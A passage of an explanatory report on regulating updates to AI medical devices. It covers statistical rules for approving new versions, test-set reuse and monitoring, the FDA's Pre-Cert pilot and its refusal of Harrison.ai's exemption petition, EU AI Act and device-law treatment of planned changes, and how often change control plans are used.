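A maker could release ten worse versions in a row without planning to. It might simplify the software, drop an expensive input, or train on data that no longer resemble the patients the system is used on. Each change could reduce accuracy slightly and still look reasonable.

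US law limits bio-creep between companies, because a later applicant cannot use a version updated under a change plan as its predicate. The U.S. Code also allows the FDA to clear a plan in a 510(k) only if the changed device would remain substantially equivalent to its own predicate. Some creep is still possible because each newly cleared device can serve as a predicate for the next, but the FDA reviews each step.

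### Six rules for approving updates

The main study of the problem shows a drawback of always comparing updates with the original. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated six rules that a maker might follow to release updates without asking the regulator each time.

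The simulated software sorted patients into two groups. An update was acceptable if it was better than the reference version on sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other. Two of the rules limit bad releases, meaning releases that are not acceptable when compared with every earlier release:

- The first keeps the expected number of bad releases below 0.2 in any 15 rounds of updating.
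- The second limits bad releases in proportion to the number of proven improvements, so a maker whose updates are clearly better has more room for mistakes.

The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations. The first two columns of figures give it at the end of the run, and the last gives its average over the run.

| Rule | Each proposal slightly worse overall | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and improve | Retraining on growing data (average) |
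|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Release everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest release | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Limit the number of bad releases | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limit the ratio of bad releases | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Both fell by about seven points when each proposal was compared with the latest release. Comparing with the original instead prevented nearly all of this decline.

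In the second simulation, the original software was weak, so once later versions had improved, an update could be much worse than the current version and still beat the original. The maker released about 42 updates, many of which made the software worse. The FDA advises comparing each version with the original and the most recent one, which guards against both failures.

The two stricter rules did well in both simulations, but they delayed good updates. When the maker retrained on more data, its software averaged 82.5% sensitivity over the run under either rule, compared with 92.2% when it released every update immediately. By the end, sensitivity was about 95% under the stricter rules and 96% with immediate release. Patients would have gotten an older model while the evidence for a better one built up.

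The rules also depend on stable conditions. In a further simulation, the relative performance of old and new versions rose and fell over time, and bad updates looked good at certain moments. Under the rule limiting the number of bad releases, the software averaged 68.7% sensitivity, below the 71.2% it would have had with no updates. Feng's follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same, and proposes approval rules for data that shift.

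Feng and colleagues concluded that, even in stable conditions, their two stricter rules could not control errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts analyse the device thoroughly every couple of years and that an automatic rule govern the updates in between.

### Twenty chances to pass

Testing many poor versions once each carries the same risk as retesting one poor version. If a maker proposes 20 updates that should all fail, and tests each on new cases with a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one passes is

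1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 64%

The standard can erode even if the maker is honest. When an update fails, the maker loses some work but can always propose another, whereas a bad update that passes goes to every hospital.

The standard remedy is to apply the 5% error rate to the whole series of tests. If each of the 20 tests has an error rate of 0.25%, the chance that any bad update passes falls to just under 5%. However, this also makes it harder for good updates to pass. In the intensive care alarm example, the lower limit for the change in sensitivity was −1.8 points, well inside the 3-point margin. At an error rate of 0.25%, the same results give a limit of −2.8 points, and the new model only just passes.

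Dividing the budget equally requires the maker to know how many updates it will propose. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, removed this requirement by giving each successive update a smaller share. In their settings, the first update has at most about a 0.24% chance of passing wrongly and the tenth at most about 0.0024%. The shares shrink fast enough that their total never exceeds 0.4%, however many updates follow. The number of test cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

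The researchers tried their method, continual validation, on an AI agent that decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product. A language model proposed one change to the agent in each of ten rounds. When the researchers accepted every change, the rate at which the agent wrongly declared products equivalent reached 9.8%, against a target of 5%. With continual validation it never exceeded 4.5%, and the agent still became better at recognizing products that really were equivalent.

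The researchers suggest that the approach could support change plans for medical software. But their method needs newly simulated test data for every update. Statisticians can simulate data for drug studies, whereas a company that makes software for reading mammograms needs new mammograms from real women whose cancer status is known, and it may run out of them long before it stops updating the software.

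### Wearing out a test set

Testing every version on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, but a version's score depends partly on its ability and partly on its luck with those particular cases. A maker that keeps the best-scoring versions is therefore selecting partly for luck.

Suppose 20 versions of a mammogram reader all have a true sensitivity of 90%, and the maker tests each on the same 1,000 cancers. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best of them would score about 91.8% on average. Versions of one model tend to miss the same cancers, so the best score would exceed 90% by less than that.

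Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured what happens when developers choose an update and judge it on the same data. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that scored better were false improvements, meaning they did no better, or did worse, on data that Sunaryono had set aside. The share was 38% to 64% where the apparent gain was half a point or less, but at most 4% where it was above 2 points. To reduce these errors, Sunaryono chose each update on two thirds of the data and judged it on the rest, rotating the thirds, and accepted it only if the gain was clearly above a minimum. On 12 clinical tasks using past patients' records, this cut the share of false improvements from 20% to zero.

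Reusing a test set does more damage when the developer uses the results to design the next version. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included FDA scientists, simulated a developer who tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases over 50 updates. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Testing each update separately, with a 10% error rate, let at least one inferior version through in 75% of the runs. By the end, the test results showed an AUC gain of at least 0.02, but the model's true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

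The team's solution starts by telling the developer only whether each update passed, so the developer can adapt to the test cases only through the record of passes and failures. Over 15 updates, a test could follow any of 32,767 different records. Dividing the error budget among all these possible tests guards against any strategy the developer might use, but it makes each test so strict that few good updates pass.

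When a version passed, the researchers gave its share of the budget to later tests. They also accounted for the usual similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, dividing the budget equally led to approval of two out of 15 updates on average, while the best new method approved 5.5. All of the methods kept the chance of approving an inferior version to 10% in the first simulation.

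Approving fewer updates does not necessarily make the final product worse. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a classification program over 200 rounds, testing them all on the same 2,000 cases. Accepting the best-scoring change each time led to 13 updates per run, nearly a fifth of which brought no real improvement. Their stricter method accepted about three updates per run, all of them real improvements. The final program improved by 7.02 points with the stricter method and 7.04 points with the other. With three updates, a hospital would also have fewer changes to check and explain to staff.

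### How much reuse matters in practice

Two bodies of evidence suggest that ordinary reuse of a test set does less harm than these simulations imply. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and language models and deliberately used the test set to choose their settings. The scores rose, but usually by less than they vary with the choice of training and test data, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, report that earlier researchers examined more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model, and found little sign of severe overfitting to the test data.

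This evidence only partly applies to medical devices. Stable rankings help someone choosing the best of several models, but a regulator usually asks whether a model passes a fixed mark, and even a slightly inflated score can push a borderline version past it. Fregonara and colleagues also found that a model not tuned on the test set is at an unfair disadvantage when compared with one that was. The original version of a device is at the same disadvantage if its maker tuned the new version on test cases that were never used to develop the original.

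The usual explanation for the good record of contests is that developers respond mainly to a clear new best score. Allouah and Duchi proved that this protection weakens when there are many measures, because many more versions can be best at something. In the worst case, the test set must then grow with the square root of the number of versions submitted, instead of with its logarithm. Medical tests also report many measures at once, such as sensitivity for each age group and type of scanner. When Allouah and Duchi attacked four sets of language-model tests, the attacker's model came first on the reused cases but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials if the attacker saw results for each task, and in 49% if it saw only overall records. These attacks were deliberate, and the researchers leave open how often the problem arises in normal development.

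When a maker builds on a foundation model, the test cases may also be in the model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 public tests of language models and found that some models could reproduce whole questions with their reference answers. Limiting what developers learn from test results doesn't solve this problem, because the model has already seen the cases.

### Errors too rare to see

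A version can pass every test described so far and still make a serious mistake that no test case happened to reveal. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit, and it works out at approximately

upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

An X-ray reader that finds all 300 collapsed lungs in a test might still miss 1 in 100. To rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the maker needs a perfect score on about 3,000 X-rays that each show a collapsed lung. If 1 X-ray in 200 shows one, the maker must search through about 600,000 X-rays. A single miss raises the requirement from 3,000 cases to more than 4,700.

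The maker needs this evidence for each version, because retraining can make a model lose an ability it had. To have 95% confidence in 20 versions together, the maker needs about 6,000 cases per version. If it reuses the same cases, a developer who learns which collapsed lung the last version missed can train the next one on similar images, and a perfect score is then weaker evidence of how the model will perform on patients in general.

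Comparing the old and new versions directly takes much less work. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only on cases where they give different answers. Suppose a maker has both versions judge whether each of 100,000 archived X-rays is normal, and they disagree on 400. Before any radiologist looks at them, the maker knows that the versions' error rates on the archive differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. Radiologists then need to judge only those 400. If the new version is right on 210 and the old one on 190, the new version made 20 fewer errors.

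The comparison does not reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the first version still needs the full test. It also requires answers that are definitely right or wrong, so it does not cover judgements of quality, such as whether one drafted reply to a patient is better than another.

### Answers that arrive late

No test before release can settle everything, so regulators also expect makers to monitor their devices in use. Monitoring requires comparing the software's answers with the true ones, which can take years to learn. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test by GRAIL that looks for early signs of cancer. GRAIL's study used a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months as the reference standard. Some patients would never get a clear answer, and doctors differ in how they define a diagnosis.

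Even when outcomes are known promptly, there may be too few of them to reveal a fault. Suppose a hospital finds ten cancers a month, and a fault lowers its software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 70 cancers, or seven months of data. Pooling results from many hospitals is faster, but it can hide a fault that affects only one of them.

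Checking more often does not solve this, because monitoring is also a repeated test. A hospital that checks each month's results separately, at a 5% error rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong. It can reduce that chance by dividing an error budget across its checks, as makers can across updates, but it then takes longer to notice a real fault.

Some signs of a problem are available immediately, such as the share of X-rays that the software calls abnormal. A sudden jump in that share is worth investigating, but it may come from a flu outbreak as easily as from a fault, and a model can lose accuracy while the share stays the same.

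### Advice that changes the outcome

Some software changes the outcomes it predicts, because people act on its advice. A hospital might use a model to predict which patients will return unexpectedly within 30 days, so that nurses can call them. If the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have returned without a call, and the calls prevent half of those returns, the hospital will record 20 returns and 80 apparent false alarms. Without the calls, it would have recorded 60 false alarms, so the successful calls make the model look worse.

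Retraining on those records makes things worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that a model trained on outcomes improved by successful care can underestimate the risk to later patients who may not receive that care. In the example, the new version would learn that such patients have a 20% risk and might stop flagging them. The nurses would then stop calling, and the risk would return to 40%. A test on the same records would not reveal the mistake, because the new version would match them better than the old one did.

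The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If software calls a scan normal and nobody investigates further, a missed cancer may never enter the records, and the hospital counts the reading as correct.

Feng's later work, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), uses a readmission model to argue that average accuracy is not necessarily the best thing to monitor, and that where predictions affect outcomes, monitoring has to address a causal question, such as how many patients would have returned without the calls. The hospital could answer this by withholding the model's advice for a small random group of patients. It could also compare flagged patients whom nurses called with those they didn't, assuming the records capture every important difference between the two groups. That assumption is doubtful if nurses tend to call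 the patients who worry them most.

Another approach is to adjust the model in stages as people respond to it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, developed a way to recalibrate a model repeatedly while keeping its risk of error within a set limit at every stage. They tested it in numerical experiments on predicting loan defaults, where a lender's decision can influence whether the borrower defaults. Hospitals have a harder choice. Withholding advice that seems to be working could harm patients, but if every patient receives it, hospitals have to rely on the doubtful comparison.

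## Approving the maker or its update process

Testing every new version is slow, and some of the evidence arrives years late or never. A regulator could instead approve something that changes less often than the software: the company that makes it, the hospital that builds and uses it, or the process by which a company releases updates. Any of these would cover more than a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which covers one device and a list of changes to it. But the objection to all three is that a good track record does not show that a new product works.

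### The FDA's attempt to certify software firms

In July 2017 the FDA launched a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, and later enrolled nine firms. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the agency would assess a firm's commitment to quality and then decide whether a given product of that firm needed review before sale. Any such review would be shorter than usual. After sale, evidence from real use would have to confirm that the product was still safe and effective.

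FDA staff appraised the firms in person and remotely, and spoke to people from software engineering, clinical affairs, customer service and human resources. According to the FDA's closing report on the pilot, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency identified 250 indicators and measures and sorted the common ones into nine categories. These included complaints, defects, security, regression testing (checking that a new version still does what the old one did) and rollbacks (returning users to an earlier version after a bad release). The FDA learned more from the indicators than from a firm's written procedures alone.

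The staff also noticed that some firms used their indicators better than others. Some could show only that they had followed their own procedures. Others tracked indicators to keep their devices safe, and the most mature could point to a specific improvement that an indicator had prompted. The FDA never turned these differences into a score it could apply to every firm. It had deliberately begun without fixed criteria, so the early appraisals were not specific enough to support decisions about devices.

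The agency also tried using appraisals in place of some software documents in past applications. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the firm was precertified or a full report they could examine in depth. A short summary left them with more questions than they had before, especially if they had not seen an appraisal.

The FDA mostly conceded the objection. It found that a firm could submit information about its general methods once for several devices. But an appraisal could not replace the review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The pilot also had too few devices and volunteer firms (nine) to test whether firms with better indicators made safer products.

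The closing report called for a change in the law for several reasons:

- The FDA could not require the firms to supply anything beyond what existing law demanded. They gave extra information voluntarily, but in forms that were hard to compare.
- The agency had to limit formal use of the new approach to the De Novo route, for new types of device. A De Novo decision sets conditions for a whole type of device, so conditions designed for an appraised firm would also have applied to later, equivalent devices from firms that the FDA had never appraised.
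- Device law dates from 1976 and sorts devices into rigid classes, which the FDA considered a poor fit for software that changes quickly.

The nine-firm limit came from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or firms identical questions. The FDA concluded that it could not practically run Pre-Cert under its existing powers, and suggested that Congress add a new route alongside the old ones. Three months later Congress authorized PCCPs, which leave the approval attached to a device.

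### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt experienced makers from some reviews. US law lets the agency exempt a type of moderate-risk device from the 510(k) requirement if a 510(k) is not needed to assure safety and effectiveness. If the FDA does not respond to such a petition within 180 days, the law treats it as granted.

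FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) sets out a request to exempt four types of software from premarket notification: software that detects abnormalities on scans, software that helps to diagnose them, software that does both, and triage software, which alerts staff to urgent scans. To qualify, a maker of triage software would have needed an earlier clearance for triage software. For the other three types, an earlier clearance for any one of them would have been enough. The maker would also have had to monitor its products after sale and meet new requirements on transparency and training. The existing rules for each type of device would have stayed in force.

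Under these terms, a company with clearance for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms could have started selling software that diagnoses lung nodules on CT scans. It would still have had to test the new product, but the FDA would not have reviewed the results before sale.

Harrison.ai argues that delay also harms patients. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post on the company's website, describes software that radiologists in Sydney or London can use to check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once. In the United States, the company's nine clearances cover 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. The post cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and rural hospitals where X-rays taken at night may wait much longer for a reader. The delays are real, even though Harrison.ai would profit from the exemption.

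*The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), a RealClearHealth opinion article by writers with ties to Harrison.ai, argues that the FDA relies too heavily on review before sale because Congress designed the system for products with fixed and limited outputs. The writers would rather treat AI like doctors, whom licensing boards and hospitals reassess throughout their careers. The comparison partly supports the other side, since hospitals usually authorize surgeons to perform particular procedures, and a good record in one does not authorize them to perform others.

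### Why radiologists objected and the FDA refused

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to decline the petition. RSNA (2026) argued that success with one product does not guarantee success with the next, because performance depends on the training data, the patients, the type of scan and the disease. It also warned that AI failures in radiology may go unnoticed, such as when software misses a tumour, whereas a broken scanner is usually obvious. Yet RSNA agreed with Harrison.ai that requiring models to stay locked can create risk as patients and scanners change. It wanted the FDA to make PCCPs mandatory and to let radiologists, as well as makers, report device problems directly to the agency.

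The American College of Radiology (2026) reported its members' concerns and listed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, but did not ask the FDA to refuse it. One concern was that companies might seek an easy first clearance just to qualify for the exemption on harder products. To prevent this, the college suggested requiring an earlier clearance for the same type of device, with similar technology and in a related medical area. Experience with chest CT could then count towards software for abdominal CT, but experience with flat chest X-rays could not count towards three-dimensional chest CT.

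The college also pointed out that the work of checking devices would move to hospitals and clinics, which are not paid specifically for it. Large hospitals might cope, but small practices would have to trust the maker. Hospitals would also lose the summaries the FDA publishes with each clearance, the main public source on how a device performed in testing. The college wanted a public summary for every exempt device and wanted makers to sell these devices only to sites that send performance data to an independent national registry.

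Harrison.ai counted 48 public comments, most of which opposed the petition. The FDA refused it on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the 180 days ran out. In its 16-page letter, which Carey summarizes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the processes used to develop the cleared device, let alone those needed for future ones. A 510(k) shows that one device is equivalent to another, so it is weak evidence about how the company works.

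The FDA also reported that, over several years, it had put every 510(k) application for one type of radiology software on hold, always for reasons that included problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the applicants already had authorization for similar software. Harrison.ai replied that a 100% hold rate suggests the FDA's demands need a closer look.

Both readings are plausible. The FDA puts an application on hold when it wants more information, so the figure does not show how many of the products were unsafe. But if makers with earlier clearances had reliably known how to test a new product, at least some of their applications should have gone through without a hold. So the statistic is better evidence against the exemption than for the FDA's testing standards.

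The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would easily notice if a change made the software worse. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist often cannot tell without a biopsy whether the mark is right. The Nottingham study supports the FDA on this point, because the software's misses led readers to miss more cancers. Finally, the petition would have let each maker judge how much monitoring its own product needed, and gave the FDA no way to evaluate the maker's plan.

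Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 new products from experienced makers are sound. Exempting all 100 from review would avoid 95 unnecessary reviews but put five bad products on sale. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly monitoring would find the five. A single hospital may need months to notice even a large fall in sensitivity, and it would need a reliable earlier figure for comparison, which a new product lacks. A national registry could be much faster, but it would have to be running before the exemption took effect.

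The FDA suggested that makers use PCCPs to get some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai answered that a PCCP does not reduce the evidence a comprehensive product needs initially. The company particularly objects to studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. It would prefer to test the software alone because, it argues, clinicians routinely verify AI recommendations. That argument makes the device's safety depend on clinicians' sign-off, but a test of the software alone would not show whether its mistakes mislead those clinicians.

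### Hospitals that build their own models

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA when it launched Pre-Cert, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. He does not want the FDA to regulate these models as commercial devices, but does not want them left unregulated either. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

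University hospitals already complain that the current rules are unclear. UC San Diego wrote in its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that health systems hesitate to adopt a tool without FDA approval when they cannot tell whether it counts as a device. Research review boards have borrowed FDA standards to judge the risk of AI studies, so researchers may face more scrutiny than a company that sells electronic health records, even if both deploy equivalent models.

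The objection about past conduct is weaker for a hospital than for a company such as Harrison.ai. A hospital that builds a model can compare the model's predictions with what later happened to the same patients, and switch it off the day it finds a fault. Any mistakes affect only the hospital's own patients. However, a hospital that has built a good model for predicting readmissions has not shown that it can build one that reads X-rays. It may also have too few cases to test a model properly, and it would be judging its own work.

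US law already takes a similar approach to laboratories. A federal certificate covers the laboratory, which may design and use its own tests without applying to the FDA. In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have brought those tests under device law. But the laboratory must still establish the accuracy of each new test before reporting patients' results. A regulator could treat hospitals the same way, approving a hospital's ability to test models and requiring it to test each model and keep the evidence for inspection.

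In February 2026, University of California Health, which runs six academic health centres, asked the federal government for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which developers can try out products under modified rules (*Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). A sandbox supplies evidence about a particular model, so it relies less on the institution's reputation. If several centres took part, they could also pool their cases.

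### How carmakers update approved vehicles

Vehicle regulators have gone furthest in approving an update process. In countries that apply UN vehicle rules, including EU members, a carmaker needs type approval before selling a new model, and that approval covers every car of the same design. Because later software updates could make those cars differ from the approved design, the carmaker must also have a software update management system under UN Regulation 156. This is a set of procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates.

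The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, or a technical service it appoints audits the carmaker's system. RDW's *Software updates* explains that the resulting certificate lasts at most three years and that RDW keeps checking compliance during that time. According to SecureWorld, the authority can withdraw a vehicle's type approval if the carmaker breaks the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) covers recent amendments that may require carmakers to change their systems.

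According to UL, a testing company, the procedures must require the carmaker to identify which cars need an update, check that it is compatible with each car's configuration, and determine whether it affects anything that the type approval covers. An update that doesn't, such as one to the music player, would normally go straight to owners.

Zastrow (2021), from the carmaker Stellantis, gives the example of new software that affects compliance with the UN rules on steering. The carmaker has to get its steering approval extended. The approved software also gets a new identification number, changing from R79SWIN 0023 to R79SWIN 0024, so that an inspector can tell which version a car should have. Owners receive the update only after these steps. If installing it while driving would be unsafe, the carmaker must make sure that nobody can drive the car during installation. The carmaker must also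 be able to tell the owner whether the installation succeeded.

The system avoids the objection about past conduct because the carmaker's certificate covers only how it sorts and delivers updates. The carmaker still has to show that the new steering software meets the steering rules. The sorting is the weak point. If a carmaker wrongly decides that an update does not affect the steering, it will send the update out without an extension. The audits and the three-year limit give the authority a chance to discover the mistake.

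Regulators could copy this for medical devices, but it would save makers of AI models less work than it saves carmakers. The maker of an X-ray reader could fix a security flaw or redesign a menu under its certified process. But retraining the model is likely to affect the sensitivity and specificity that the regulator examined, so most retraining would still need approval. The UN rules also set out carmakers' steering tests and limits in advance, whereas an X-ray reader's maker usually has to assemble its own test cases and persuade the regulator that they are suitable.

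### Changes that European law treats as already assessed

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the American PCCP, as it does not approve the maker or its general way of working. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For most AI medical devices, this involves a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority designates to assess products.

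Article 43(4) (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered them. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen or planned in the first assessment, which could let a maker retrain a locked model without a new assessment.

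This rule answers the objection about past conduct just as well as a PCCP does, because the assessor sees the planned changes and can ask how the maker will test them. But it gives the assessor much less to judge them by, because the article does not specify pass marks, a method for testing each update or a comparison with earlier versions. Much therefore depends on what notified bodies demand.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for planned changes. A manufacturer must tell its notified body about any change to an approved device that may affect safety or performance, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the whole device or assess only the change. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* therefore advises manufacturers to apply separate tests under the AI Act and device law, because a change that is not substantial under the AI Act may still matter under device law.

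| Change to an X-ray reader | AI Act | Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that the first assessment covered | No new assessment | Manufacturer tells the notified body if safety or performance may change |
| New software architecture that may affect compliance | New assessment | Notified body decides how much to reassess |
| New intended purpose | New assessment | Notified body decides how much to reassess |

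In June 2025 two EU advisory groups, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, tried to resolve the conflict in the first row by recommending that changes exempt under the AI Act should not count as changes under device law either. But the law firm Hogan Lovells warns in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* that this advice is not binding. Notified bodies tend to be strict, partly because European court rulings have increased their liability, and one that skipped a check might later have to defend the decision. The firm also found no specific EU guidance on what a plan should contain, and recommended that manufacturers follow the international principles on PCCPs for now.

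The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices by a year, kept those requirements separate from medical device law. The European Parliament had wanted to build the AI requirements into the laws for each kind of product, so that device makers would have one set of rules to follow. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026), the Council, which represents national governments, succeeded in keeping them separate. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, notes that these bodies will still assess a device under both laws in a single procedure, but warns that national authorities may have to designate them again for the AI work, with only one extra year to do it.

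The delay also postpones the exemption for changes planned in advance. Until the high-risk rules apply to medical devices, a company that retrains an X-ray reader for European hospitals follows only device law and gets no such exemption.

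## How certified AI devices have fared in use

When the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, it pointed experienced makers towards predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Few AI devices on the American market have one. There is little evidence on how certified devices perform after release, and much of the best comes from tuberculosis screening, where a laboratory test can soon show whether the software was right.

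### How many devices have a change plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis searched FDA databases and found 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Two other studies cover different sets of devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) is limited to a single year, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, is limited to radiology.

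| Devices counted | Total | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (Dabek's team) | 794 | 43 (5.4%) |
| AI devices authorized in 2024 | 168 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Radiology AI devices on the FDA's list up to April 2026 | 870 | 34 (3.9%) |

The counts conflict. The preprint dates 22 of its radiology plans to 2025, which with the 28 from 2024 makes 50, more than Dabek's team found in three years. The FDA's records may partly explain the conflict, because for nine of the 34 radiology devices the public database did not match the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the differences by hand. But even on the highest count, five in six of the devices from 2024 had no plan.

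Dabek's team attributed the low use to "unidentified barriers". Inexperience does not seem to be one, since companies with very different amounts of experience had obtained plans. The simplest explanation is that plans are new. The FDA authorized the first plan in the team's sample in the third quarter of 2023 and finished its guidance in December 2024. In 2025, MiRa Jacobs, an FDA official, described plans as still in their early development, according to Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*.

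The limits of the plans may also discourage makers. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on a proposal to bring such plans into EU device law, notes that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying, and that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee their changes. Some companies may decide that a plan isn't worth the work. In 2024 the median 510(k) for an AI device took 151 days from submission to clearance, which a company that releases a major version every two years can probably tolerate.

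Hospitals can learn only part of what a plan contains. For 72% of the 43 plans, Dabek's team found public information on all four elements it looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker will notify users. In the radiology preprint, the public documents' scores ranged from 0 to 8 out of a possible 8 and averaged 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but hospitals cannot consult its files to find out when their software will change.

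The most common way of notifying users was to change the labelling or instructions for use, which appeared in 70% of the plans that described a notification method. Only 30% mentioned writing to customers directly. A radiologist who read the instructions only when the hospital installed the software could easily miss an update that the maker announces only in a revised version.

### One update made under a plan

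Makers rarely publish what happened when they used a change plan. The Californian company IMVARIA is an exception. Its software Fibresolve examines chest CT scans to help doctors recognize idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, before they resort to a biopsy. The FDA authorized the software in 2024 together with a change plan. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out in one effort.

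*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1 and 2 of the system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 and version 2 detected 37. Among the other 217 patients, version 1 was right about 188 and version 2 about 191. The versions gave different answers for 10 patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the new version is probably no worse and may be slightly better.

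The test was lenient, though. Its non-inferiority margin was 10 percentage points, so a new version could have missed nearly a quarter of the cases that version 1 detected and still have counted as no worse. The company had also tested version 1 on the same 300 patients for its authorization. Their scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison gives little idea of how version 2 performs on today's scanners. The research team included IMVARIA staff.

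No published study seems to have tracked a device in hospitals after an update under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to see whether it stayed accurate or whether patients did better. For now, the case for these plans rests on the tests they contain.

### What makers had shown before approval

A change plan protects patients only as well as the original approval did, because the maker compares each update with the approved device. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 to a registered clinical trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main measure was patients' health, such as deaths, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily tasks. Of the 1,059 radiology devices,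 three had a registered trial of any kind.

These figures are probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any trial the summaries did not mention, and they did not look for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, many of which reach the market through the same 510(k) route. Some devices do not need an outcome trial. For example, MIM does not need to show that its software for outlining a bladder saves lives, because a radiotherapy team can judge the outline directly.

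The lack of public accuracy figures is harder to excuse. Of the 168 AI devices from 2024, 49 had summaries that gave both sensitivity and specificity. Those measures do not suit every device, but they often suit radiology devices, which made up most of the group. According to RAPS (2025), a study of 903 devices found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%) at the time of clearance.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want makers to run a trial of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, with patients' health as the main measure. A trial of that size could work for common outcomes such as hospital readmission, but it is far too small for rarer ones. The Swedish mammography trial had more than 50 times as many participants and still could not show that AI prevented interval cancers.

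### Recalls

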